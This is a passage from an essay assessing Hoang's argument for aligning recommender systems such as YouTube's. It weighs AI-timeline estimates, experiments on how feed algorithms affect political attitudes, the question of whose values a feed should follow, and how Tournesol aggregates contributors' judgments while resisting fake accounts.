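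Progress has since become faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a study of Anthropic, a leading AI company, after working there for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

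These studies measure how fast models are improving and do not give a date for AGI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work may be slower. He also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

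If Christiano is right, very little time remains to reduce the risk by changing public opinion through recommendations. Somebody would have to persuade or force a platform to change its algorithm. Viewers would then have to see different videos for long enough to change their minds, and politicians would have to pass laws that AI companies obeyed. Vendrov and Nixon allowed three to five years for the research alone. Hoang's plan to interest people in recommenders and later recruit them for AGI has the same difficulty. MacAskill similarly points out that the movement's own fundraising and recruitment usually take years, and that short timelines leave less time for them to produce results.

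Hoang's side could reply that changing an algorithm can affect people quickly. Facebook's experiment changed what people posted within a week, and a platform can alter billions of feeds at once. But the slowest step is probably getting the company to agree to the change.

Uncertainty about timelines is a better answer. MacAskill still sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years. He argues that if it has not arrived by then, despite a huge increase in investment, the chance of it arriving in each later year will be much lower. Slower work could then prove useful. This is a good reason for some effective altruists to work on recommender systems, but not for the movement to make recommender systems its top priority.

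People who expect AGI soon also need public support. In a poll commissioned by CeSIA, 8% of French people wanted to accelerate AI development and 42% wanted to pause or significantly slow it. CeSIA called the gap between what citizens want and what their institutions do "underexploited". *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* adds that 75% feared losing control of some AI systems. Hoang could take this as evidence that public opinion matters even if AGI is near. But most French people already have this fear without an aligned recommender, so they may lack political action rather than information. He might answer that people can tell a pollster they are worried and then hardly think about AI again, which is the problem he calls mute news.

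Hoang's case for starting with YouTube did not depend on long timelines. In 2021 he was almost certain that a recommender could become an AGI, so he saw a short timeline as a reason to start there. That argument is harder to defend because METR found the acceleration at a company that builds general-purpose models and has no video platform. His argument about practice in dealing with companies is easier to defend, because Google owns YouTube and also develops some of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Campaigners who won an outside audit of YouTube's algorithm could use that experience with Google's more powerful systems, provided they won the audit in time.

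## Whether recommender systems do the harm, and whether they can be fixed

Hoang's case depends on recommender systems having a large effect on what people think and do. When forum readers asked him for evidence of this, he relied mainly on Facebook's experiment with emotional posts and got some of the details wrong.

### What Facebook changed

Hoang dated the experiment to 2013 and put the share of posts removed at 10%. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock report in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that it ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and involved 689,003 people. In one test group, each positive post had a chance of being hidden every time a user loaded the feed, and in the other, each negative post did. The chance ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user. Hidden posts stayed on friends' own pages and could reappear the next time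 the user loaded the feed.

For many users, the change was therefore much bigger than Hoang thought, but the effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words and one more negative word per 2,500. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of a similar size. None of the effects was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. Hoang expected rearranging the whole feed to have a much bigger effect. The experiment gives less reason to expect this than he supposed, because Facebook had already hidden most positive or most negative posts from some users.

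The researchers answered this by writing that "even small effects can have large aggregated consequences" on such a big network, as quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, an article on the controversy. That may be true of moods, but it is less obviously true of vaccination, where a slight nudge matters only to parents who are already close to changing their minds. The experiment also measured feelings indirectly, by using software to count emotional words, and did not measure beliefs or habits.

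The journal later published an expression of concern. Verma, its editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, although as a private company it did not have to follow the US rules on human research. He did not question the results. The episode supports Hoang's complaint about oversight better than his claim about influence.

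Vendrov also came to doubt the evidence for specific problems, which he called "quite weak and speculative" in his reply to Shah. He said he should have featured it less prominently in his post with Nixon, but he did not think its weakness affected their ranking of causes much. Even if recommenders were causing no particular problem, he still expected some changes to be good, such as optimising for what users judge worthwhile when they look back, or letting researchers study how the systems work inside.

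Shah was not persuaded. He imagined a company that trained its system on too few of these judgments, so that it recommended terrible things the judgments didn't cover. Or people might look back and reject all their "unvirtuous fun", then stop using the service because it had become dull. He thought that without a specific problem to solve, it was hard to know whether a change would do good or harm.

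### Political feeds

Researchers have since run much better experiments, mostly on American politics. During the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts. After three months, their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes had not changed significantly. Other experiments on Meta's platforms reduced reshared posts, like-minded sources or political advertising, and also found no effect on polarization.

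These results count against the claim that ranking alone makes people hostile within a few months. They are weaker evidence against Hoang's position, because a chronological feed is not an aligned one. In this case, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content than the algorithm had.

Experiments that only switch an algorithm off can also miss its effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations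 into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

The likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing afterwards. This could also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. But only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who choose it may differ from other users.

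The algorithm did not significantly affect which party people supported or their *affective polarization* (hostility towards supporters of the other party). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed affective polarization by targeting particular posts. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and had a language model check political posts for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down some participants' feeds for a week and added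 more such posts to others'.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American society. Anger and sadness also changed by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were reading, but there was no significant difference in the survey a day after the experiment ended. The effect on mood therefore seems to have been brief, while the effect on attitudes to opponents lasted at least until then.

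A longer experiment found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. Some rankings promoted posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

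The most discouraging result for Hoang is that, over six months, none of the rankings significantly affected how much participants knew about the news. One ranking filled up to 15% of people's feeds with posts from credible news organisations, chosen to match their interests, but it only reduced polarization slightly. Hoang's argument about health, animals and charity depends on people learning from better recommendations.

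The commercial results were more encouraging. The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can improve its feed without necessarily losing business. Hoang expected companies to resist changes that lost them attention, but on this evidence some changes would lose them very little.

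### A week and a decade

No such experiment has lasted for years, the period that matters most to Hoang's argument. Stray and colleagues think six months was probably long enough for users to adjust, which usually takes about three months. But their extension changed what individual participants saw on a desktop computer, while everybody else kept the old feed, so politicians and video makers had no reason to behave differently.

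Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking systems could have a large effect by changing what people post. People learn from a ranking system what kind of post spreads and make more of it, so in time everyone has a different set of posts to choose from. An algorithm could do this while barely persuading anyone in the short term. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure the effect, but it shows why small effects in studies lasting a few months cannot settle whether recommender systems do harm.

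Hoang saw it as a difficulty that video makers adjust to each new algorithm, but this could also help him. If YouTube rewarded careful videos, people might make more of them, which would also benefit viewers who ignore recommendations. How well this would work depends on how easily video makers can fake what the algorithm rewards.

None of these experiments used YouTube, Hoang's main example. Gauthier and colleagues mention that earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. The experiments also did not measure vaccination, donations or meat eating, so Hoang's estimates of lives saved are still guesses. The evidence supports a modest effect on political attitudes, and it is unclear how far this extends to anything else.

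### Whose values?

Even a powerful recommender would need a goal. One reader of Hoang's 2020 post objected that he was describing a system aligned with effective altruists' values. The reader argued that socialists, libertarians or feminists could just as easily claim that an aligned recommender would introduce people to their own ideas, and that the average meat eater probably does not want to see videos about animal suffering.

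Another reader thought the plan might backfire. YouTube seemed to be moving towards mainstream content, so the company might use better alignment methods to further exclude non-mainstream subjects such as animal rights and existential risk.

Hoang's best reply is the distinction between preferences and volitions that he and El Mhamdi drew in their book. A meat eater might avoid a video about farming tonight but still prefer, on reflection, to know how farms treat animals. If so, recommending the video would serve the viewer's own values. But somebody has to find out whether the viewer would prefer that on reflection. If the designer just assumes so, the original objection still applies, since people tend to believe that others would agree with them if they thought harder.

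Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, while posts that X's algorithm promoted tended to express values they ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

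The researchers suspect replies are partly responsible. People sometimes reply to posts because they disagree with them, and X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". An algorithm that learns from arguments may show people more of them. Epstein and colleagues stress that nobody has yet tested this explanation experimentally. They also ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual, which is essentially what Hoang's reader had asked.

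Another commenter in the discussion between Vendrov and Shah proposed that a recommender's policy be set by *mini-publics*, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone else. Shah agreed that this could help but had no strong reason to think it would. He worried that a system designed to bridge divides might stop recommending politics altogether and leave people ignorant.

### How Tournesol combines judgments

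Tournesol, Hoang's practical answer, asks people what YouTube should recommend widely, which takes more thought than clicking. Contributors choose two videos and move a slider towards the one they would recommend more. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, encouraging better habits, and being entertaining and relaxing.

In the 2021 paper, Hoang and colleagues say they chose comparisons because people use rating scales differently. A mathematics video with very strict reviewers might get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video with generous ones. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because each person only has to say which of two videos is better, and by how much.

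The software, Solidago, first turns each person's comparisons into individual scores, using a method related to those that rate chess players from game results. If someone strongly prefers video A to B and slightly prefers B to C, the software finds the three scores that best fit both answers.

It also weights each person's vote. Someone with an email address from a trusted organisation, such as the World Health Organization, receives a trust score of 1. A Gmail address does not qualify, because anyone can open many accounts. Trusted users can vouch for others, but a single vouch passes on only about 0.13 of the voucher's trust. People with no trust can still vote, but the software limits the total extra weight given to insufficiently trusted users on each video. Private ratings count half as much as public ones.

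Next, the software puts everyone's scores on a common scale. It uses up to 100 of the most active users with enough trust as a reference, and adjusts other people's scores based on videos that both groups have rated. Contributors mostly rate videos they like, so it also shifts the scale until about 15% of rated videos fall below zero. Zero is meant to represent a random YouTube video.

The last calculation combines the scores. Suppose Alice and Bruno, both fully trusted, give a video 1 and 0.8 on the common scale. Carl, who is untrusted, gives it −5 to bury it. A simple average would be about −1.1, and Carl could reduce it further by giving a lower score.

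Solidago instead looks for a combined score that balances several pulls. Each contributor pulls the score towards their own with a strength equal to their voting right, however far away it is. A further pull draws the score towards zero and grows stronger with distance. In the simplest version of the formula, without uncertainty about anyone's score, the combined score *m* is the number that minimises

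5*m*² + |*m* − 1| + |*m* − 0.8| + |*m* + 5|.

Alice and Bruno pull upwards with a total strength of 2, and Carl pulls downwards with a strength of 1. The pull towards zero has a strength of 10*m*, so the forces balance when *m* is 0.1. Carl would get the same result by entering −500. Without him, the score would be 0.2.

Carl gets a full vote despite being untrusted, because the limit allows 2 votes of extra weight plus a tenth of the trusted votes, or 2.2 in all. If he opened 100 accounts, they would share those 2.2 votes.

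| Who rates the video | Simple average | Combined score | Score shown, from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bruno | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Alice, Bruno and Carl | −1.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Alice, Bruno and Carl's 100 accounts | −4.9 | −0.02 | −2 |

Fake accounts can narrowly outvote two trusted contributors who liked a video, but a third such contributor would bring its score back above zero. The protection is weakest for videos with few ratings.

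Tournesol uses a different setting from the one in this example. It favours videos that nearly everyone considers good over those that half the contributors love and the other half hate. This makes it harder for one faction to promote its favourites, but it should also increase the influence of hostile low scores relative to favourable ones. The setting also carries some of the risk Shah described, since an important video about a divisive subject could score worse than a pleasant one about astronomy.

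Tournesol only partly answers the objection about values. It replaces the designer's judgment with that of volunteer contributors, who are unlikely to represent YouTube's viewers. The contributors also say what they would recommend to everyone, which may not be what a particular viewer would choose on reflection. The 2021 project recorded response times and slider movements partly to help researchers distinguish considered judgments from quick ones. Three years later, Hoang and colleagues still listed learning people's volitions as future work.

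### Growth and regulation

By September 2024, Tournesol had more than 10,000 active users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. On average, each user had made about 19 comparisons and each video had appeared in about 11. This is a substantial collection of human judgments, but it covers only a tiny part of YouTube. The whole system ran on a server with a four-core processor.

Hoang and colleagues tested the software on simulated users, and its scores became more accurate as the share of trustworthy users rose. Several active contributors also told them that the software interpreted their ratings better than before. Both results concern whether Tournesol can combine judgments, and neither shows whether its recommendations change what viewers know or do.

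In a 2024 forum discussion of recommendation AI, one reader wrote that Tournesol had some audience but seemed to struggle to grow, even though its software was fairly mature. Another replied that the software was not really mature, especially for content in languages other than French. Growth matters more to Tournesol than to most websites, because a new video's score doesn't mean much until several trusted people have compared it with other videos.

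The first reader was also unsure whether anyone could successfully put pressure on companies like Facebook and TikTok. Someone replied that people had said the same about AGI safety, where governance work had turned out to be much more tractable than expected.

The European Union already regulates recommender systems through its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and to pay for independent audits. The audits address Hoang's complaint about Google and don't depend on Tournesol attracting more users. The law's weakness may be enforcement. A participant in the 2024 discussion said the team responsible was understaffed and suggested that effective altruists could help by finding ways to detect violations automatically.

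The Act also requires these platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling users. This option may have limited effect, since switching off the algorithm in the experiment on X did not measurably change people's opinions.
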